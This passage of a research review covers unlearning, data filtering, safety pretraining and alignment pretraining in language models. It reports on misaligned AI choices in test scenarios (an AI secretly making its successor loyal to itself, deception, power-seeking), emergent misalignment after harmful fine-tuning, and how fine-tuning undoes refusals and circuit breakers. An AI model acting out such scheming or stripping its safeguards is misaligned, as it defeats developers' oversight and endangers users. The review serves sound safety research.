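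It is uncertain how much this matters for large models. Springer and colleagues didn't see the decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the decline might appear in larger models after more training. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning also help. Rofin and colleagues found that models trained with smaller updates kept more of their general ability at the same loss on the fine-tuning data.

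### Why dispositions may differ from abilities

All of these experiments measure whether a model can answer or solve something, whereas a disposition, such as honesty or a willingness to refuse dangerous requests, concerns what it does by default. Pretraining on the web probably provides plenty of examples of both good and bad conduct, so a base model can usually produce either within a few tries. A shortage of correct samples limits reinforcement learning on hard problems, but it should therefore rarely limit training for good behaviour. Even if reinforcement learning only raised the probability of outputs the base model could already produce, that could be enough to make good behaviour the default.

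One success in 1,000 tries may be all that a user needs for a mathematics problem, but a high pass@k is a safety concern when the request is dangerous. An assistant that helps with such a request in 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning also has trouble removing behaviour that rarely occurs during training. With eight samples per prompt, a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time would appear for fewer than 1% of prompts, so training would seldom penalise it directly.

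A checked solution is also better evidence of an ability than good behaviour is of a disposition. A model that repeatedly writes correct proofs can evidently write them, but a model that behaves well on every training prompt may behave differently when it has more to gain or can tell that it isn't being tested.

The habits in Countdown are the closest thing to dispositions in these experiments. A small amount of text gave Llama a tendency to check its work, and reinforcement learning strengthened that tendency because it led to correct answers. When Llama learned four habits at once, reinforcement learning strengthened two and weakened the other two (working backwards from the target and setting intermediate goals). A tendency towards honesty could fade in the same way if later training rewarded only correct answers, and heavy reasoning training might outweigh earlier data meant to encourage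 honesty.

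## What later training can remove from a language model

In the Countdown experiment, reinforcement learning made two of Llama's four new habits rarer. The model may have lost those habits, or it may still have them but show them less often. Tests of its answers can't easily show which.

Suppose a developer trains a model to reply "I don't know" to every question about dentistry. If this deletes the model's dental knowledge, recovering it means teaching the model dentistry again. If it only suppresses the knowledge, a differently worded prompt or a little training on a few dental questions could bring it back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning (training a model to forget selected material), separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it. It calls suppression the more pragmatic goal because complete erasure is hard to guarantee. True removal also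 often means changing all the weights, which takes a lot of computation and may damage the model.

### Telling deletion from suppression

One way to test whether later training has removed information is to train a probe on the model's internal representations. If the probe can recover the information, it is still there. But as in the speech experiments, a failed probe doesn't show that the information is gone.

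The other main test is relearning. Researchers train the model briefly on the material it seems to have forgotten and measure how quickly the old performance returns. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) defines two differences for this purpose:

$$\Delta_u = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_u), \qquad \Delta_r = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_r)$$

Here $E$ is the score on the forgotten material, and $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights before unlearning, after unlearning and after brief relearning. If the score goes from 60% to 25% and back to 58%, the initial drop $\Delta_u$ is 35 points and the drop remaining after relearning, $\Delta_r$, is only 2, so the forgetting was reversible. The relearning has to be brief because any model could learn the material from scratch with enough training, so the best control is a model that never saw the material. If that model needs 5,000 examples to reach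 58% and the unlearned model needs 50, most of the knowledge was still in the unlearned model's weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this control to show that a model's behaviour is a poor guide to what it retains. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same predictions, was about as slow as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what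 its weights still contained.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on the same questions with and without unlearning, and treats the difference at each layer as a direction that represents the suppression. Shifting the activity back along these directions recovered unlearned knowledge, and directions computed from English questions also worked in other languages, to varying degrees. One shift per layer can hardly contain the answers to many separate questions, so the answers were presumably still in the weights. The recovery figures are upper bounds because the paper tuned the strength of the shift on the same questions it used to measure recovery.

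### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

According to an influential early account, fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer over old abilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly, including some built by converting a program directly into weights. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, so the model could keep counting the old letter and add that number at the end.

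Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an ability the model already has. The wrapper often occupied only a few weights or neurons, and disabling these restored the original ability. A linear probe could still read the original answer, and a little training on the old task brought the ability back. Tests on a model trained on simple children's stories supported these results. But the researchers studied only fine-tuning with learning rates well below those of pretraining, and their training data put little pressure on the models to delete anything.

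In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues concluded that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers, makes models less toxic by turning down a few "toxic" neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this explanation on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. When the researchers instead set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their activity after DPO, the score fell only to 0.488. Across the four models, such neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

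The rest came from small shifts spread over the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, so toxicity fell overall. Transferring the activity of all the neurons that had moved away brought Llama's score to 0.278, close to the result of DPO itself. This rules out an explanation based on a handful of neurons, but it doesn't suggest that DPO deletes anything. The weights that determine what each neuron contributes hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.99 between their values before and after training.

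More recent work suggests that suppression and deletion can both happen, but at very different speeds. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these expansions (half of them in the main experiment). The models soon stopped generating the missing expansions, but still processed them correctly in a prompt and represented them as equivalent to the remaining ones. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

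Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how weights move. Suppose each training step moves a weight by about $\eta$, the learning rate. If the steps all push in one direction, the weight has moved by $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If they push in random directions, they mostly cancel, and it has typically moved by only $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} = \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} = \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

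With a learning rate ten times lower, a steady push needs ten times as many steps to have the same effect, and random drift needs a hundred times as many. In tests with three learning rates, the suppression of behaviour scaled like a steady push and the loss of representations scaled like random drift. So the training seems to have suppressed the missing expansions directly, while random drift slowly degraded the model's representations of them.

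They found the same pattern in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. French almost vanished from its output well before step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before about step 100, but relearned it much less readily after that. Larger code-writing models showed a similar gap between an ability disappearing from the output and becoming harder to recover, but only in some cases.

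Long fine-tuning can therefore delete some of what a model learned in pretraining, but it isn't a promising method of removal. Drift in the weights presumably damages whatever the new data don't exercise, including abilities the developer wants to keep. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could also preserve the suppressed representations indefinitely.

### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

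Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. This account, which is the one based on data compression mentioned earlier, makes a stronger claim than the survival of old abilities.

A model's loss on a text, measured in bits, is also the space needed to store that text with the model's help, so a model that predicts a text better can compress it into a smaller file. Ji and colleagues therefore treat training as compressing three datasets together: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. They assume that the datasets are statistically independent, that the model fits the combined data as well as its size allows, and that the probabilities of different texts follow the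 same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in each dataset.

Let $L_P$ and $L_A$ be the losses on the pretraining and alignment data, $k$ the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the alignment data, and $l$ the size of the new data divided by that of the alignment data. As Ji and colleagues interpret their theorem, both losses rise as $l$ grows from near zero, at rates related by

$$\frac{dL_A}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{dL_P}{dl}\right)$$

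The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant". If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data gets worse roughly a thousand times faster than its fit to the pretraining data changes. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. The definition of its compression measure conflicts with the sentence explaining which direction is better, and under the stated assumptions the two losses can't both rise. Before any new data arrive, the model minimises the total loss $kL_P + L_A$. At a minimum, a small change leaves the total the same to first order, so

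$$k\,\frac{dL_P}{dl} + \frac{dL_A}{dl} = 0 \quad \text{at } l = 0$$

The pretraining loss and the alignment loss must change in opposite directions. The proof gives both changes the same sign because its approximation drops a term as large as the result. When the new data are independent of the other two datasets, as the theorem assumes, the alignment loss falls and the pretraining loss rises. Training on unrelated text spreads the model's predictions more evenly, which helps slightly on the small alignment dataset, the one the model fitted worst. The rule that the smaller dataset's loss changes more holds, but it doesn't imply that the model returns to its pretrained behavior.

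The theorem also assumes that the model fits all the data at once, so it doesn't account for training order. Suppose that 45% of responses in the pretraining data and 1% in the alignment data are bad, and that the pretraining data are a thousand times larger. A joint fit would give about 44.96% bad responses, so alignment training would have almost no effect in the first place. In practice, post-training comes after pretraining and changes behaviour a great deal.

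The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In the first experiment, the researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and had each write responses. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' responses, and later versions on earlier versions' responses. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But some text is easier to predict, whichever model is learning it. A fairer comparison would subtract the loss each text gets from the model that wrote it.

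In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started the second stage more positive, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behaviour again. Experiments with safe and unsafe answers gave similar results. So did training on negative reviews before positive ones, which suggests that part of the effect is the model learning from its most recent data. That doesn't explain why more positive training led to a lower final score, but the extra practice with film reviews may have made the models quicker to learn from other reviews.

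The rebound was stronger in larger models among those with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and it also appeared at 72 billion. It was also stronger after more pretraining, in versions of one small model trained on 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may rebound more because they learn faster from the negative examples. Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining can also make weights more fragile in general, so a faster fall needn't mean a pull towards the pretraining data. Separating these explanations would require fine-tuning the aligned models on neutral text and checking whether they move towards their original behaviour or just get worse.

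### Three ways to remove knowledge

If ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses a dangerous skill, developers who want to remove it have three main options. They can apply unlearning to the finished model, train a new network to copy the unlearned model (distillation), or leave the relevant text out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the last option on biology knowledge related to weapons. The results below come from different models and tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

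| Method | Main cost | How well it withstands further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | A short round of training | Usually fails within several hundred steps |
| Unlearning, then distillation | 60–80% of the computation of retraining, in small models | Close to a model that never saw the material |
| Filtering the pretraining data | A new pretraining run | Held up for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens |

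Unlearning methods can be crude. One used by Lee and colleagues trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on unwanted text, while keeping its predictions on other text accurate. This method needs very few labelled examples and works well until someone trains the model further.

Distillation works because a new network can learn only what shows in the old one's predictions. Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to models that knew English and Korean, or several kinds of arithmetic, and distilled each result into a network with random weights. The new networks relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, one method left a model that could still solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it was meant to forget, and only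 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was meant to keep. With the best method, those figures were 1.3% and 80%.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned network and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the network unchanged, and setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ restarts it from random weights. More damage made the unlearning harder to reverse but took more computation to repair. The table gives the computation for the strongest damage tested. The method required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would require checking all of it.

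The results were weaker on a realistic task, WMDP, a public test of biology and cybersecurity knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge useful to weapon makers. Distillation made unlearning more durable in a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair stage was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones could add unlearning before distillation at little extra cost.

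### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. A less strict version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

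The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's four-choice biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

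The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Before any further training, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, whereas the filtered models gained no biological knowledge from that text. The filtered models also withstood training on relevant scientific papers for more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards did.

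This is strong evidence that later training is a poor substitute for leaving knowledge out of the pretraining data, at least when that knowledge appears in a small share of documents. Leaving it out doesn't make a model permanently safe, however. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens isn't much, and that someone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material, since WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

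Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Filtered models answered well when each question came with a summary of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining the two methods gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. A company that keeps its model's weights private may find this weakness useful, because it could give trusted users a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

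Adding false information didn't help either. The researchers rewrote biology papers to contain errors and mixed the altered papers into the last stage of pretraining. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even incorrect biology text made the models better at guessing which answers are plausible.

Filtering seems to work much less well on dispositions than on factual knowledge. Two other teams found that models pretrained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of those teams' models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They suggest this is because facts about a virus are precise and come from few documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no special knowledge. A model can probably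 learn to be rude from almost any large collection of text. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since no single experiment has compared the two kinds of filtering on the same models, but it is a reason not to assume that filtering out text about AI would work as well as filtering out virology.

### How much ordinary post-training forgets

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after widely used kinds of training. They found much less forgetting than is often reported in studies of continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another. This suggests that ordinary post-training is less likely to delete unwanted knowledge by accident than those studies would imply.

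They followed individual questions, because an average can hide losses behind gains. They also corrected for lucky guesses. If a test has $n$ choices per question and accuracy goes from $a$ to $b$, their measure of forgetting is

$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a}{n-1}\,(1-b)$$

where $F$ is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong. The last term estimates how often that happens because a lucky guess became an unlucky one. Suppose accuracy on a four-choice test falls from 80% to 76%, with 10% of questions going from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. The correction is about 1.6 points, so true forgetting is 8.4%, twice what the fall in the average suggests.

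Harmon and colleagues found that training base models to follow instructions mostly caused low to moderate forgetting, where low means below 10% and moderate means up to 20%. The largest losses were in culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved. Larger models forgot less. Reasoning training on base models caused similar forgetting and larger gains, while narrow training on code sometimes caused high forgetting. The effect of narrow training may explain part of the disagreement with continual-learning studies, which often train on one narrow task at a time.

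Some of the measured forgetting came from how models presented their answers, not from lost knowledge. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the right answer inside a program, or replied with a number when the test asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues therefore caution that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the models still have.

Developers can't rely on ordinary post-training to remove knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. The finished assistant can still access most facts the base model could recall, and there is no obvious reason why dangerous facts would be an exception. Even if a model's dangerous-knowledge score falls after post-training, developers need a relearning test to find out whether the knowledge is gone.

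## Putting alignment into pretraining: experiments on models built from scratch

If post-training preserves most of what a base model learned, developers could try to make the base model behave better from the start. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. They labelled offensive text instead of deleting it, so that the models could still learn grammar and facts from it without imitating it.

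In the best method tested, conditional training, a small classifier scores each sentence of the pretraining text for toxicity, and a program puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of the sentence. The model then learns from the marked text by ordinary next-token prediction. Developers generate text from the finished model by giving it the "good" marker to continue from.

Suppose that after a certain passage, 10% of the sentences in the training data are insults. Without markers, the model's loss is lowest when it gives insults a probability of 10%, and it will produce them at about that rate. The markers split the same probability into two parts:

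$$p(\text{next}) = p(\text{good})\,p(\text{next}\mid\text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(\text{next}\mid\text{bad})$$

The model still learns what insults look like, but it learns to associate them with the "bad" marker. If the classifier is accurate, the probability of an insult after the "good" marker is close to zero. Any insult the classifier misses gets the "good" marker.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, while their scores on ordinary language tasks stayed about the same. The models' score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 when the markers were used throughout training, 0.0018 when they were used only in the last half and 0.0023 when they were used only in the last tenth. Starting earlier also meant more marked text in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Conditionally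 trained models were still vulnerable to a determined attacker, and their answers kept getting worse through ten rounds in which another model refined its hostile prompts.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text itself. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers scored web pages for harm, and a language model then rewrote the moderately harmful ones to explain the harm. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages became short moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request.

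Every model went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, they all refused nearly everything they should. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken a model's refusals, and measured how many harmful requests the models complied with.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
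| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and a safer search | 8.4% |

Leaving out harmful text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each later row adds one ingredient to those already in place, so the rows don't show the effect of each one alone.

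The warning tags in the last row are special tokens scattered through harmful pages. While the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to a warning tag. The search partly acts as an output filter, which anyone with the weights could switch off. When the team added the tags only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. But that model had ordinary pretraining, while the 8.4% model seems to have had all the other ingredients, so the tags may explain only part of the gap.

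### Text about AI and the alignment prior

A base model can continue a text as many different characters, and its alignment prior depends on the character. It might predict that a kindly doctor will tell the truth and that a con artist won't. If much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive their makers or seize power, the model may predict that an "AI assistant" will do the same, and then behave that way when a developer gives it that role. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

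In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on four versions of the same data. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. The first version was ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a list of terms to remove nearly everything about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. The last two versions were unfiltered, but about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AIs behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

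To measure misalignment, they used 4,174 questions that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on publications about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Other language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 based on a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

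| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Random guessing gives 50%, so the baseline model only slightly preferred the aligned action. Filtering strengthened that preference, which fits the theory. But the list of filtered terms included neutral ones such as "large language models", so the filter removed much more than stories of dangerous machines, and the result doesn't show how much those stories contributed.

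Adding good examples worked far better than filtering out bad ones, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples had no effect on those questions. But the textbook set is a fairly easy test of generalisation because the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on overlapping subjects.

How closely the documents match the questions seems to matter a lot. In another experiment, the team used fiction during midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion. This helped much less than the documents about high-stakes choices. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because most of the text in novels is plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply what it learns from stories about a friendly companion to a decision about its own shutdown. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt that cheerful stories about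 AI would be enough.

### What happened after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table comes from tests where the prompt told each model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline, so the difference made by the pretraining text remained after post-training.

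The comparison is weaker evidence of how good post-training can be. The added documents were aimed at the test, which covered deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, two ordinary models of similar size trained without the added documents, scored 8% and 13% with the same prompt. They differ from the experimental models in many other ways, but their scores show that developers can reach a rate near 9% without those documents.

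The model with bad examples ended at 21%, well below the baseline. This is hard to reconcile with a simple view of the alignment prior. In the earlier illustration, a fixed reward gap multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by the same factor whatever the starting rate. But here, with a plain prompt close to the one used for the base models, post-training multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by about 0.86 for the baseline, 0.35 for the model with bad examples and 1.4 for the model with good ones. The formula doesn't strictly apply, because much of this post-training was imitation. Still, a base model's misalignment rate was a poor guide to how much post-training would change it.

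### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Tice and colleagues point to a possible explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, where Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with toxic language. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for its abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

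| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but after every correction it was less toxic. The difference was small for fine-tuning on examples and large for steering, which shifts the activity of selected parts of the network away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. But the weakly steered 4chan model was both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the strongly steered clean model.

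Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores rare concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Steering the network away from a heavily entangled concept also disturbs anything that overlaps with it. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, a rare kind of sequence became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Linear probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model.

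About ten percent was the best share for steering. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, although they stayed less toxic than the clean model. The best share would probably differ for other models and other kinds of bad behaviour.

The documents about bad AI may have worked in the same way, by giving the model a clearer representation of misaligned behavior that post-training could then suppress. Nobody has tested this on the models from Tice and colleagues. Researchers could use probes to look for such a representation, and check whether steering against it works better in the model trained on these documents than in the baseline.

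### Early or late?

That explanation must fit the results when the bad examples came late in training. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the invented documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. Each received about 500 million tokens of them, roughly a tenth of what the original versions received. The table again shows misaligned choices on the article questions.

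| Added documents | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AI | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good AI | Extra stage at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Bad AI | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AI | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad AI | Extra stage at the end | 74% | 43% |

Documents added late in training had the largest effect on the base models, whether the examples were good or bad. For good examples, adding them in an extra stage at the end gave the same result after post-training as inserting them throughout, although without the system prompt, insertion throughout did slightly better (13% compared with 15%). A developer could therefore apply the extra stage to an existing base model and revise the model with little compute.

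After post-training, the model that saw bad examples late was more misaligned than the 34% baseline, while the model that saw them throughout was less misaligned. Either the timing or the tenfold difference in the amount of bad examples could explain this. Oddly, the second model's misalignment also fell sharply in roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, even though the share of bad examples stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no error in their setup that would explain the drop.

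In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to add the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from *Safety Pretraining*. Their models, again with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on safe text alone before any of this material was added. The researchers added it to the mixture at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

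The best time to introduce the material depended on how the researchers generated the answers. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when they first received the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and least safe when they never received it. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at around 20% worked best. With a search that avoids warning tags, starting immediately was usually best, presumably because the model had more practice at predicting the tags. The exception was that a delayed start made this search work better against an attack that looks for a string of characters to make a model comply. Linear probes also separated harmful from harmless text more cleanly in models that received the material earlier.

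Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn about safety deeply. But a model that starts training on safety material later also sees less of it. They reply that the models with the most safety material weren't consistently the safest. This rules out more always being better, but there could still be a best amount rather than a best time. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same number of safety documents and vary only when they appear.

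### Does a better start protect against later training?

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, whereas the elasticity account would predict a drift back towards the base models' rates. This held for both the model with good examples and the baseline, so in this test the baseline also kept what it had gained from post-training.

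A better alignment prior gave no reliable protection against later harmful training. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned all four models on subtly harmful medical advice, financial advice and sports recommendations in turn. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the four pretraining versions was consistently more resistant. After this fine-tuning, one model that had earlier trained on good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

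Pretraining text can affect how far narrow misalignment spreads, at least in an artificial setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on a small model trained from scratch on invented sequences. Every task had two equally coherent kinds of answer, one labelled aligned and the other misaligned. In one task, the aligned answer was the last step of a sequence and the misaligned one was the first. The researchers pretrained the model on a mixture of both kinds, trained it to give only aligned answers, and then trained it to give misaligned answers on one task in one subject area.

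The experiments also measured how often the misaligned answers then spread to other subject areas. On the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The spread on the hardest task also grew relative to the misalignment in the area where the model was fine-tuned, from 20% to 37%, so the increase wasn't only because the narrow training had worked better.

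These findings don't necessarily conflict with the negative result from Tice and colleagues. The invented documents made up only about 1% of their pretraining text, a much smaller change than Askin and colleagues made. Giving advice may also be more like the easy task, since a language model has read a great deal of it. But the artificial answers have no moral content, so they can't show whether a model that has read about good AI would resist pressure to do harm.

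### Costs and limits

The good examples somewhat reduced general ability. Across seven tests, the average score after post-training was 49% for the baseline, 45% with good examples throughout and 47% when they came late. With good examples throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense, while the ability to follow precise instructions was unchanged. Four points is a noticeable average loss for a change to 1% of the data, though Tice and colleagues call it minimal.

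Some of that loss may be chance. When the team added the same good examples to the filtered text, the model scored 84% and 66% on those two tests, about the same as the baseline, but lost 11 points in mathematics. The researchers trained each version only once, because one model took about 20,000 GPU hours. The paper's error bars come from rewording the questions, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. This uncertainty matters more for the puzzling results with bad examples than for the fall from 45% to 9%, which appeared in several versions of the experiment.

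The questions are also simple. In each, the model makes a single choice between two actions described for an AI, and that choice may not match what the model would do over a long task with real tools. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore easily tell which action is aligned, and could choose it whatever its disposition. On a separate personality questionnaire, post-training removed most of the differences between the four models, so the effect of the documents may be fairly narrow.

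Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which is now a large part of post-training at leading companies. The Countdown experiments showed that such training can weaken behaviors it doesn't reward, so OpenAI's later test of the same data on its own models is an important check on their results.

### The text or the loss?

Tice and colleagues used next-token prediction throughout and changed only the text. Their experiments can therefore show that text about AI influences how a model answers questions as an AI, but not whether a model pretrained with a different objective would have learned more or less from the same documents.

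Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering and three methods that change the loss. Unlikelihood training rewards the model for giving low probability to each token of a bad sentence. If $p$ is the probability of such a token, training maximises $\log(1-p)$ instead of $\log p$. The other two methods keep $\log p$ but give more weight to sentences with better scores.

These choices led to quite different behaviour in models trained on the same source text. The two weighting methods reduced bad output only slightly and made the models less capable. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity and made models the most resistant to hostile prompts in that test, but much worse at understanding passages. When used to stop models from leaking personal information, it didn't harm their understanding of passages, but it helped little. Conditional training and filtering, which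 change the text but not the loss formula, were usually the best at reducing bad output. Filtering reduced capability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

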